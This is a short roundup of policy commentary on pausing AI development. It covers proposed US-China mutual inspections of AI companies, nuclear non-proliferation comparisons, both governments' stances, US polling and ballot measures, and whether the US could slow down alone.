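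Reliable technology for verifying how chips are used will take time to develop, but AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for it. The US and China could place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to buildings, work logs and internal messages. Inspections would be quicker to set up, though each government would have to let its main rival see some of its most valuable secrets.

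The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. This objection is more serious for AI, because one country that broke an agreement to slow AI could cause a catastrophe everywhere, while only four new nuclear powers in over 50 years might count as a success for arms control.

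The hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can check on the other. According to Nautilus, both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders in November, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but neither the essay nor the agency's statement amounts to an offer to pause.

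Opinion in the United States may be moving faster than policy. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Krueger reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November, and takes this as support for pausing AI itself. The votes are weak evidence of that, since people may oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills. But Krueger also cites polls in which Americans of all parties favoured a pause.

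The United States could also begin alone. ChinaTalk argues that the US would probably keep its lead if it slowed down moderately, because Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models and methods and would have less to copy. It therefore favors regulating without waiting for an agreement. Such a slowdown could give the American and Chinese governments time to negotiate, but a ten-year pause by one country would still not be safe.
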